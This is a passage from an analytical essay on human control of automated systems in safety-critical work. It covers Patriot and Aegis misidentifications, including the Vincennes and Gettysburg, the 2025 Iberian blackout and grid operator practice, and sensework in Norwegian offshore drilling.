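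An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His objection is persuasive, because a crew is unlikely to use an abort button in the last seconds if its training has given it no reason to doubt the track.

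### Trust without testing

Hawley had expected accidents of this kind. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could cause confusion. Patriot works lower down, among many aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its rules too "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

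This changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to control each step. The Army was pleased with the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then shortened training and used less experienced crews. After the 2003 shootings, a warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that in his paper he had predicted everything that happened.

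The Defense Science Board also found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to follow all the traffic around them. Training also relied on what the Army's own inquiry called rote drills. Hawley points out that crews trained this way become brittle like the software, because neither can cope with situations it was not prepared for.

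US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons. Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone sit at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Meaningful human control requires authority, information, skill and time. Patriot operators had the authority to stop a launch but often lacked the other three.

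After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley thought it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before the Air Force can give permission. The policy did no harm in 2003 only because no more ballistic missiles came.

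The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, and that operators still made mistakes like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script. He called such accidents "normal" in Perrow's sense, but his evidence fits Perrow's stricter use of the term poorly. That use applies to organisations that try very hard to play safe, and the Army had ignored a specific warning for eleven years.

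### Why most alarms can be false

How far operators should trust an alarm depends on how accurate the computer is and how many real missiles there are. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements during about 41,000 friendly sorties (single flights by one aircraft). It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at roughly 4,000 to one.

Suppose that the computer recognises every real missile but misclassifies one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It then gives nine correct alarms and

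41,000 × 0.001 = 41 false ones.

The share of false alarms is

41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 0.82, or 82%.

A computer that is right about 99.9% of friendly sorties is therefore wrong in more than four alarms out of five. Other error rates give these results:

| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
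| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 9 | 31% |

False alarms and correct alarms are equally common when the error rate is 9 ÷ 41,000, or about one in 4,600. If the enemy had instead fired 900 missiles, the same computer with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have given 41 false alarms out of 941 alarms, or about 4%. It would be sensible for an operator to trust the computer almost completely in a heavy missile attack, but the same trust was dangerous in Iraq.

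The error rates in this example are invented, but the actual results followed a similar pattern. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft, although this was only about one loss per 20,000 sorties. Several Patriot units could also detect the same flight, and each could misclassify it. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. Errors also tend to cluster, since interference may cause a radar to produce several false tracks.

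Crews can sometimes be right to fire even when a high share of alarms are false. The coalition feared chemical warheads, so a crew might reasonably shoot at something with an 18% chance of being a missile. But the crew should first look for any other evidence it has time to obtain.

The physicist Theodore Postol said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was grounded. His reasoning about base rates is sound, but the crews did not believe they were firing at aeroplanes. They would also have needed to doubt the computer when it labelled a track as a missile.

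### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an Aegis crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. In Scharre's account, an Iranian F-14 fighter took off at almost the same time and then turned away. The crew confused the two tracks and came to believe the airliner was the fighter, heading for their ship.

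Aegis had information suggesting the aircraft was an airliner. Flight 655 was following its usual commercial route, and its transponder was replying to IFF signals. The ship sent warnings on military and civilian frequencies and received no answer. The captain gave the order to fire, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

The captain had reason to fear an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles the year before, killing 37 sailors, and US forces had sunk several Iranian ships in April. Once the ship's crew had decided an F-14 was attacking, they could take the unanswered warnings as confirmation. But an airliner's crew might also fail to answer, for instance because they did not realise the warnings were for them.

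Scharre concludes that the Patriot crews trusted automation too much, but that more automation might have helped the *Vincennes*. Its crew was trying to follow a gun battle and two aircraft at once, whereas software following a well-written rule would have checked the route and the transponder however busy the crew was. This is plausible only if whoever wrote the rule had expected an airliner in the middle of a gun battle and the equipment was working.

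Responsibility also extends beyond the crew. *Machine failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, uses the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootings as evidence that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to such disasters. Hawley makes a similar criticism of Patriot. The Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most of the realistic testing until the end, when it is too late to change much. As a result, a display can contain the right data but make it hard for a busy crew to find.

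### How Aegis crews prepare for automatic fire

Scharre believes the Navy learned from the *Vincennes*, and he describes its later practice mainly through Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer *Ramage*. Months before a deployment, the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis study the mission, the region and the likely threats. They draft the rules for automatic engagement, and the captain approves them.

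One set of air defence rules applies when people have time to judge each threat, and another applies to attacks with too many missiles for the crew to keep up with. The rules are also tested together, because two rules that are safe separately may interact.

On arriving in the region, the crew tests the rules against the real traffic there to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. They can do this safely because a key switch cuts the electrical power needed to fire. With the key on red, the computer can pick targets but no missile can launch. Patriot's standby launchers provided a similar barrier in 2003, but Aegis crews rehearse exactly what happens when someone turns the key to green.

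Galluch's team demonstrated this in a simulator. In manual mode, they identified a threat and fired in well under a minute. Semi-Auto more than halved that time, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer kept the key on red until Galluch gave the order, and turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the team destroyed its own missile in flight.

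Only the captain may activate the rules or delegate this power, in writing, to the officer on watch. Galluch had 18 years' experience and had served on three Aegis ships before taking command. He told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, as long as they were tested and ready.

According to Scharre, the two systems differ in whose intentions their rules record. Aegis's rules record what the captain wants, so the captain's judgement is still involved when the computer fires. Patriot's rules recorded what its designers and testers wanted, and its operators might not fully understand them. But both kinds of rule contain only what the people who wrote them thought of in advance, so either can fail in an unforeseen case.

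This careful preparation resembles the HRO habits of preoccupation with failure and sensitivity to operations. Scharre therefore groups Aegis crews with submariners and carrier deck crews, and argues that only organisations of this kind can run such weapons safely. Thomas Dietterich later extended this argument to artificial intelligence in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). Hawley agrees that Patriot units were not HROs. He told Scharre that Aegis crews also benefit from using their system every day at sea, which quickly shows them how good they are. Patriot crews in peacetime mostly watch their screens, and the Army judges their commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which discourages demanding training.

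Scharre supports his comparison by noting that no Aegis ship had repeated the *Vincennes* disaster in nearly thirty years. But a ship that patrols for months without firing has few chances to shoot down the wrong aircraft, while Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns happened within a month of war. His main witness was also an unusually experienced captain, working in a simulator. A fairer test would be a long period of real combat, which the Navy faced in the Red Sea from late 2023.

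### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni group that had attacked the ships with missiles and drones hours earlier. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

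The Navy's investigation attributed the shots to the captain's decision, which it called wrong given the information available to him. It also found that the ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had repeatedly dropped out and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system sometimes showed old data or failed to match an aircraft's reply to the right track. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed.

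Intermittent faults are easy to tolerate because the display is correct most of the time, but they are especially dangerous because operators cannot tell from the screen when it is wrong. The people on watch that night did not know that the IFF was failing. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have told every new watch about the fault and required another form of identification before any shot.

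The crew also had poor information about which aircraft were in the air. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. The captain was surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. Later, observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the two jets "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems.

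The false belief that all friendly aircraft had landed reversed the base rate in the earlier example. If no friendly aircraft are flying, anything approaching the ships is probably hostile, and a missing IFF reply seems to confirm it. A crew that reasons correctly from this false belief can shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Practising together, as carrier crews do in their workups, might have exposed some of these problems. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One official told investigators that the group never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

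People outside the cruiser noticed the mistake. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's legal officer was the first on its staff to see that something was seriously wrong, after noticing friendly markings on what the display had shown as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that calls to stop firing were ignored or unheard.

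U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes. The Navy uses this term for stepping in firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. It also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult, because the *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute. The better opportunity was before the first launch, when someone could have asked whether every jet had landed.

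Scharre's idea of using automation to prevent a mistake like that of the *Vincennes* would have been less reliable here. A rule against firing at aircraft that answered IFF would have depended on the same faulty equipment that the crew relied on. The rule would have needed a second condition, such as holding fire whenever the IFF or the data link had recently failed. The Houthis could have benefited from that delay.

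The *Gettysburg* case supports Scharre's view that safe automation depends on the organisation, but it is evidence against his claim that Aegis crews as a group had already achieved high reliability. One crew can lose good habits while the Navy's manuals and training courses stay the same. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

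Investigators who look for lapses after an accident will usually find some, and other ships may have had the same lapses without shooting down a friendly aircraft. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and more than 30 of its warships had taken part in the fighting. The fault alone therefore cannot explain why the *Gettysburg* fired. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. It could learn more by checking how other crews handled the fault, including whether they knew about it and what else they used to identify aircraft.

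## Electricity grid control rooms

The people who run an electricity grid have to act all day, and they share the work with automatic equipment that reacts much faster than they can. On 28 April 2025, this equipment disconnected one Spanish power plant after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds.

### What operators keep in balance

Power plants have to generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at that moment, because the wires cannot store any. If generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. Before any control responds, the frequency falls each second by

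*f* × *d* ÷ (2 × *H*).

Here *f* is the normal frequency and *d* is the shortfall as a share of the capacity of the running generators. *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full capacity. Suppose that a European grid with an *H* of 4 seconds suddenly loses 10% of its generation:

50 × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.625 hertz per second.

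The frequency would fall to 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds, at which point European grids begin to cut off customers automatically. No operator can respond in that time, so automatic controls adjust the power plants. The operators' job is to make sure beforehand that enough plants are running with capacity to spare.

Voltage also has to stay within limits, and it depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce a surplus, which pushes the voltage up. Generators can absorb this surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators switch in and out.

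Other problems develop more slowly. An overloaded line heats up and sags for some minutes before automatic equipment disconnects it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes and bringing in power from elsewhere takes 15, the operator has five minutes to choose.

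### Reliability professionals in California

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied how people work under such deadlines at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. California had broken up its electricity monopolies in the 1990s and expected a market to match supply with demand. In 2000 and 2001 the market failed badly, and the operator had to order rolling blackouts several times. Roe, Schulman and their colleagues interviewed the staff and watched them work in the control room during the crisis and in the years after it. Their main account is the book *High Reliability Management* (2008).

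They concluded that the grid's reliability came mainly from the controllers, schedulers and engineers in and around the control room, whom they called reliability professionals. These people worked between the system's formal design, with its rules and market software, and events as they happened, such as a plant failure. They knew the official scenarios and had learned from long experience to recognise patterns across the whole grid. For example, a rule might require a certain reserve on hot days, while a dispatcher who knows that one plant often starts late in the heat would call on it an hour early.

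The California controllers kept the electricity supply steady by constantly changing what they did, because they could not control the weather, the market or the power plants. Aircraft carrier crews and nuclear operators, by contrast, try to keep their routines the same so that deviations are easy to notice.

### Four operating modes

Roe and Schulman sorted the controllers' work into four modes according to how unpredictably conditions are changing and how many options the controllers have for responding.

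| | Conditions fairly steady | Conditions changing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Many options | Just in case | Just in time |
| Few options | Just this way | Just for now |

A hypothetical summer shift could pass through all four modes. At six in the morning it is cool and several spare plants are available, so the controllers work *just in case*, with more reserve than they need. The main risk is that they stop paying attention. By noon demand is well above the forecast and clouds are making solar output erratic. The controllers can still call on plants and buy power from neighbours, and they work out a new solution to each problem *just in time*. They may misjudge something because they are handling so much at once.

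At four o'clock a large power plant fails, and the neighbouring states have no power to sell. The controllers use whatever means they have left to get through the next few minutes, *just for now*, although relieving one line may overload another. At five the shift supervisor declares an emergency and orders the local utilities to cut power to groups of customers in turn. This steadies the grid but leaves only one course of action, which everyone has to carry out *just this way*. The danger is that someone does not comply.

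Roe and Schulman considered *just for now* the most dangerous mode. In this mode, disturbances keep arriving while the controllers use up their options, so each mistake leaves them fewer ways to correct the next one. Cutting off customers is unpleasant but restores some control, and a supervisor who delays it too long may lose the whole grid.

The scheme came from a single organisation in an unusual crisis, and it has no fixed threshold for when conditions count as "changing fast", so two observers could classify the same hour differently. It is more useful for prompting controllers to ask how many options they have left than for predicting a blackout.

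### The Iberian blackout

Europe's grid operators and regulators set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout of April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the sequence of events in more detail.

| Time | Event |
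|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation runs across the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage in Spain begins to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
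| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

In an oscillation, generators in different regions swing against each other, as if springs connected them. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol, reducing Spanish exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. The oscillations died down, but the same measures raised the voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32.

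Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them run at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute, in EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), the lowest power factor in use was 0.98, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. If all the plants ran at that setting, the reduction removed

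500 × 0.2 = 100 megavars

of absorption just when the grid needed more. (A megavar is the unit of reactive power that corresponds to a megawatt.) The same plants could have absorbed more as the voltage rose if the rules had let them respond to it.

Protective equipment then began disconnecting plants to save them from damage, but each disconnection reduced absorption further and raised the voltage for the plants still connected. The panel found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems, which the operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected. This makes it hard to say where the operators' system ended, a difficulty that Antonsen and Le Coze raise about high-risk systems generally.

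Both countries' automatic schemes for cutting off customers worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. The schemes act when frequency falls, and this failure began with high voltage. EPRI thinks they may have raised the voltage further, since cutting off customers leaves more lines lightly loaded. Greater inertia would not have saved the grid either. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much more of it. In the formula above, a larger *H* slows the fall in frequency but does not lower the voltage.

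Automatic equipment did separate the peninsula from France, and apart from a small area near the border, the rest of Europe kept its power.

### What the operators could still do

The most obvious remedy was to switch in more shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, partly because operators had switched some reactors out when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Operators had to decide on each switch and make it manually. If that took two minutes, they had to decide by 12:31:19, two minutes before Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step. The voltage did not start its final rise until 41 seconds after that deadline.

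The operators would therefore have had to act while the grid seemed to be settling down, with poor information about how little margin was left. pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators were supplying. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its daily planning assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. The panel found that several large conventional plants had not absorbed as much reactive power as they should have. In resilience engineering terms, the operators were relying on the plants' "work as imagined", meaning how the plants were expected to perform.

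Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, by EPRI's count. In one ten-minute period, they switched out 17 reactors, switched in five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid could survive the next failure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so rapid switching can make its last result out of date. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had.

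This closely resembles Roe and Schulman's *just for now*. The Spanish operators had few conventional plants to control voltage with, and each remedy dealt with one symptom while making another worse. But the controllers in California generally knew when they were short of options. In Spain the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was within limits, so the worst appeared from the readings to be over.

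Blame for the blackout is still disputed, and the sources are not neutral. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies that own generating plants, paid for EPRI's study, which predates the panel's final report. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists employees of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator among the members. The panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

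Red Eléctrica has a good argument that the reactors cannot replace generators that adjust continuously as the voltage changes, because reactors are either on or off. Its assumption that the generators would comply is harder to defend because, according to Enlit, they had fallen short before. The regulator also bears some responsibility because, according to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to help control voltage and was waiting for approval.

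After the collapse, people had to rebuild the grid piece by piece. They used power from France and Morocco and started some plants without any outside supply, which engineers call a black start. Several attempts to build up a local grid failed, so crews had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone links to some plants and local distributors broke down. Portugal had its grid back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m. Black starts are so rare that few operators have done a real one, and the panel recommended realistic tests every three years.

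### When the older choice becomes unsafe

Switching reactors by hand was once a reasonable way to run the Spanish grid. In a chapter of Le Coze and Antonsen's *Safety in the Digital Age* (2023), Roe and the software developer Scott Fortmann-Roe discuss how such choices hold up over time and describe four trade-offs that developers face. The table adds examples from grids that are not in the chapter.

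| Traditional safety choice | Alternative | Example from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | More features | A few key readings, or a display that also combines prices and forecasts |
| Human operation | Automation | Switching reactors by hand, or by an automatic rule |
| Stability | Improvement | Keeping a proven control program, or replacing it |
| Redundancy | Efficiency | Running spare plants, or only the cheapest |

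Safety specialists usually prefer the left-hand choices, and there is evidence on their side. Roe and Fortmann-Roe cite Google's estimate that changes to its systems cause about 70% of its outages. Google manages this risk with an "error budget", a permitted amount of downtime per quarter. For a service that must be available 99.9% of the time, the budget for 90 days is

90 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 130 minutes.

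A team that uses up its budget has to stop adding features until the service is reliable again.

Roe and Fortmann-Roe nevertheless doubt that the older, stable choice is always safer. A system that nobody changes can become obsolete as its surroundings change, which they regard as a safety problem in its own right. Defences against hackers, for example, become outdated because attackers keep improving. Roe and Fortmann-Roe ask whether people really want a grid that is stable until it fails catastrophically, or would prefer one with frequent small defects that engineers can fix as they appear.

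Slides by EPRI (2025) note that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability. This mattered less while many conventional plants were running. On the day of the blackout, fewer plants were scheduled to control voltage than on any earlier day that year. The emergency schemes were also outdated, since engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of power.

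The argument has limits, which Roe and Fortmann-Roe partly acknowledge. In a large internet service, any component should be able to fail without bringing down the whole service, and Netflix deliberately breaks connections in its network to check this. A grid operator has to prevent some events entirely and cannot cause a national blackout as an experiment, so it has fewer safe ways to test whether a change is an improvement.

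The panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. An automatic switch that acts when the voltage passes a set limit is faster than a person and still easy to understand. Its designers would have to choose the limit and the delay before it acts carefully, because a switch that reacted to every swing in an oscillation could make matters worse.

### AI assistants for operators

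Several European network operators want more ambitious help. Mussi and colleagues worked with the French and Dutch grid operators, the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air traffic service to describe what AI assistants might do in their control rooms.

Grid engineers now rely largely on experience to find ways to relieve an overloaded line, and they test each idea in a simulator. A proposed assistant would recommend actions and learn from the engineers' responses. On the railways, a system could reschedule trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. Alternatively, an assistant could propose timetables and check those that dispatchers suggest. In air traffic control, a program would forecast when supervisors should split or merge sectors of airspace, and either recommend the change or make it.

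These are plans and requirements, not trial results. Mussi and colleagues say that real examples of people and AI learning from each other in this way remain limited, and that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, struggles with very large networks. The California operator has adopted generative AI for a narrower task, helping staff go through outage reports. Even there, a missed outage could matter, because a simulation that includes an out-of-service line may show the grid as safe when it is not.

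An assistant is most useful when operators still have minutes or hours to decide. In Spain, it could not have helped after the first plants disconnected. It might have helped at about 12:20 by warning that the standard measures against oscillations would use up the remaining voltage margin, but it would have needed better data than the operators had. Without live figures for the missing reactive power or the plants' true disconnection settings, it could have recommended reconnecting one more line and wrongly predicted that the voltage would stay within limits.

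## Offshore drilling in Norway

An offshore drilling crew has a bigger gap in its information than the grid operators in Spain, who lacked live figures for one important quantity. The well runs through rock that nobody can see, often several kilometres below the rig. The crew and the specialists ashore have only sensors, rock samples and models to judge whether oil or gas is about to rise towards the rig.

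### The well and the people who watch it

The crew drills with a long steel pipe with a bit at the end. Pumps send a heavy fluid called mud down the pipe, and the mud returns to the rig around the outside, bringing up crushed rock. The weight of the mud also holds back the oil, gas and water in the surrounding rock. If the mud's pressure is too low, these fluids flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. If the pressure is too high, the mud cracks the rock and leaks away.

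The last defence is the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves that can seal the well. The driller, who runs the equipment from a cabin on the rig, has the authority to close it at once.

Instruments near the drill bit send readings to the surface as pressure pulses in the drilling mud. Sensors on the rig measure the flow, the pump pressure and the level in the mud tanks. A crew member checks the screens that sieve rock out of the mud, among other duties. Engineers and geologists ashore compare the live data with models of the rock. The Norwegian industry calls this integrated operations. According to *Remoteness and sensework in harsh environments*, integrated operations presuppose clearly defined work processes and a strong division of labour between making decisions and carrying them out.

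The work is also divided among an oil company, a rig contractor and several service companies. Some don't share their raw measurements for business reasons, and specialised software tends to separate one profession's data from another's.

Companies have been developing robots that handle pipe on the drill floor, and software that compares live readings with a model and warns the driller early. Such software leaves the decision with the driller, so it is no higher than level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

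### Sensework

Haavik (2014) introduced the term "sensework" for safety-critical work in which groups of professionals put together pieces of information to make sense of a situation. They have little direct access to what they are dealing with and depend heavily on sensors and models.

An invented example shows what this involves. A well is 3,000 metres deep, and the mud has a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre. With the pumps off, the pressure at the bottom is the density times gravity times the depth:

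1,500 × 9.81 × 3,000 ≈ 44.1 million pascals, or 441 bar.

When the pumps are running, friction raises the pressure by 15 bar to 456 bar. The rock cracks at about 450 bar, so a little mud leaks into it during pumping. When the driller stops the pumps to add another length of pipe, mud keeps flowing out of the well. This may be harmless mud that the cracks push back as the pressure drops and they close, or it may be a kick, in which fluid from the rock enters the well.

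| Evidence | Source | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The well lost 3 cubic metres of mud in the past hour | Tank sensors | Mud is coming back from the cracks |
| The flow is not slowing down | Flow meter on the rig | Kick |
| The returning mud contains slightly more gas | Gas detector on the rig | Possible kick |
| Fluids in the rock are at about 435 bar | Model ashore | The mud is heavy enough |
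| No pressure reading from near the bit | The pulses need flowing mud | None |

The driller does not wait for an agreed explanation, and closes the blowout preventer after 2.5 cubic metres have come back. Since the well had apparently lost 3 cubic metres, all of this could be mud from the cracks. Then the mud engineer remembers that a colleague moved one cubic metre to another tank during that hour. The well therefore lost only 2 cubic metres, and at least

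2.5 − 2 = 0.5 cubic metres

must have come from the rock.

The crew needs to know whether the flow is harmless before its next step, because the usual remedy for a kick is heavier mud. A mud density of 1,530 kg/m³ would bring the pressure to about 450 bar even with the pumps off, which could have reopened the cracks if the flow had been harmless. Half a cubic metre may also be close to the error of a tank sensor on a rolling rig, so the specialists would want the gas readings to support the calculation before they relied on it.

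Software that compared the two volumes would have found nothing wrong, because it had no record of the transfer, a routine piece of work that nobody ashore had seen. Haavik argues in *Making drilling operations visible* that people handle such complexity partly by making hidden work visible to each other.

Haavik also studied a real drilling operation in which measurements disagreed, and found that shared understanding had no significant effect on how well people worked together. This seems to contradict Klein and colleagues, who thought that partners in joint work need common ground. Both may be right, since specialists can disagree about a well and still know what the others need to hear from them. The mud engineer in the example had to realise that the transfer mattered, but did not have to share the geologist's model.

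More instruments do not necessarily make this work easier, because an extra sensor can settle a disagreement but can also add a reading that conflicts with the others. Haavik's *Challenging Controversies* (2011) examined new tools for interpretation, diagnosis and automation, and identified a set of controversies characteristic of drilling.

### Standard software and adaptable work

The mud transfer also illustrates the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Petter Almklov and Stian Antonsen argued in 2019 that digital systems can make this gap more dangerous. *The significance of trust in maintaining safety during digital transformations* (Pareliussen, Giskeødegård and Wahl, 2026) summarises their argument that procedures and software both represent work as imagined, while real work depends on the situation and on timing. Because digital systems enforce a standard way of working,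 they can remove the flexibility that people need to work safely.

A digital procedure can have different effects from a paper one with the same steps. For example, a maintenance program might not open step six until someone has entered a reading for step five. A technician who finds the gauge broken could write a note on a paper form and carry on with a safe alternative. In the program, the technician has to either stop the job or enter a false number, which would lead managers ashore to believe that the work went as planned.

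In earlier research, Almklov and colleagues found that remote monitoring can also give managers more control and shift attention from safety to performance targets. Linn Iren Bergh of Norway's petroleum regulator similarly warned in *HF and digitalization* (2022) that the amount of measurement and reporting can add to time pressure and make people perform worse.

Pareliussen and colleagues held 16 focus groups with managers and senior officers of Norwegian shipping companies. Crews valued the better data and the remote help with repairs, but many still had to enter data by hand, sometimes for both the shipowner and the customer. A chief engineer said digitalisation "often means double or triple reporting". Crews used to check their own figures when they wrote reports. Now that much of the reporting is automatic, staff ashore have to check the data, and one technical manager said it was not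 good enough.

These ships were crewed, and the researchers chose companies known for their interest in digital tools. The interviews are good evidence of extra work and weaker data checks, but they do not show whether the ships had more accidents. The officers complained mostly about duplicate reporting and poor training, which a company could correct without giving up standard systems.

Standards can also improve safety. Carrier crews notice errors because everyone knows how a landing should sound, and a ship's officer can find an alarm faster if every screen has the same layout. Almklov and Antonsen's argument is most convincing when software requires work to be done in a set order and provides no way to record a justified exception.

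### Where does the system end?

The relational view of sociotechnical systems leaves it uncertain whether the programmer who wrote the driller's warning software is part of the system. Le Coze and Antonsen point out that any feature that lets a system work in a new way also adds a way for it to fail, and brings in new people who can cause or prevent that failure.

They call this the migration of risk. Safety researchers traditionally distinguish the "sharp end", where people handle the hazard, from the "blunt end", where others design and manage the work. An engineer ashore who adjusts a model during drilling belongs to both. Authority may also move. A remote centre can centralise decisions, but digital systems can spread responsibility to outside specialists, who become reliability professionals like those Roe and Schulman found in California.

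The term "risk migration" may be misleading, because automation can add new risks without removing all the old ones. A pipe-handling robot improves safety by taking people off a dangerous drill floor, but the well can still blow out, and a software fault can now contribute to a blowout.

A company still needs a practical boundary, which it could set by asking whether an unannounced change by each supplier could alter what the driller sees or prevent a safety device from working. The boundary would include a supplier that recalibrates the flow meters but would normally exclude one that provides canteen software.

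Norwegian law partly settles who is responsible for safety by giving oil companies a "see-to" duty to make sure that their contractors work safely. Johnsen and Park (2025) report in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, has itself described problems in the cabins where contractors' drillers work, including poor ergonomics, distractions from the main task, and upgrades made without an overall plan. The duty is harder to fulfil through a long chain of software suppliers, because the oil company may not know who they are.

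### What the regulator found

Havtil, called Petroleum Safety Authority Norway until 2024, supervises an industry that had about 25,000 offshore workers at the start of 2022. It has audited automated drilling, alarm systems, hand-held devices and new forms of cooperation between companies. Under its earlier name, it reported that new systems often greatly changed people's tasks and how they worked together, but that companies paid limited attention to human factors when they developed and introduced these systems.

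Bergh later analysed automated operations with two colleagues, Teigen and Dørum. Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *CRIOP*, quote their 2024 article as finding a lack of focus on human factors both in development projects and in operations. Case studies of automated drilling give a more detailed picture. The difficulties fell into five areas:

- whether users took part in the design
- how well the systems worked together and handled alarms
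- whether developers used suitable methods and standards
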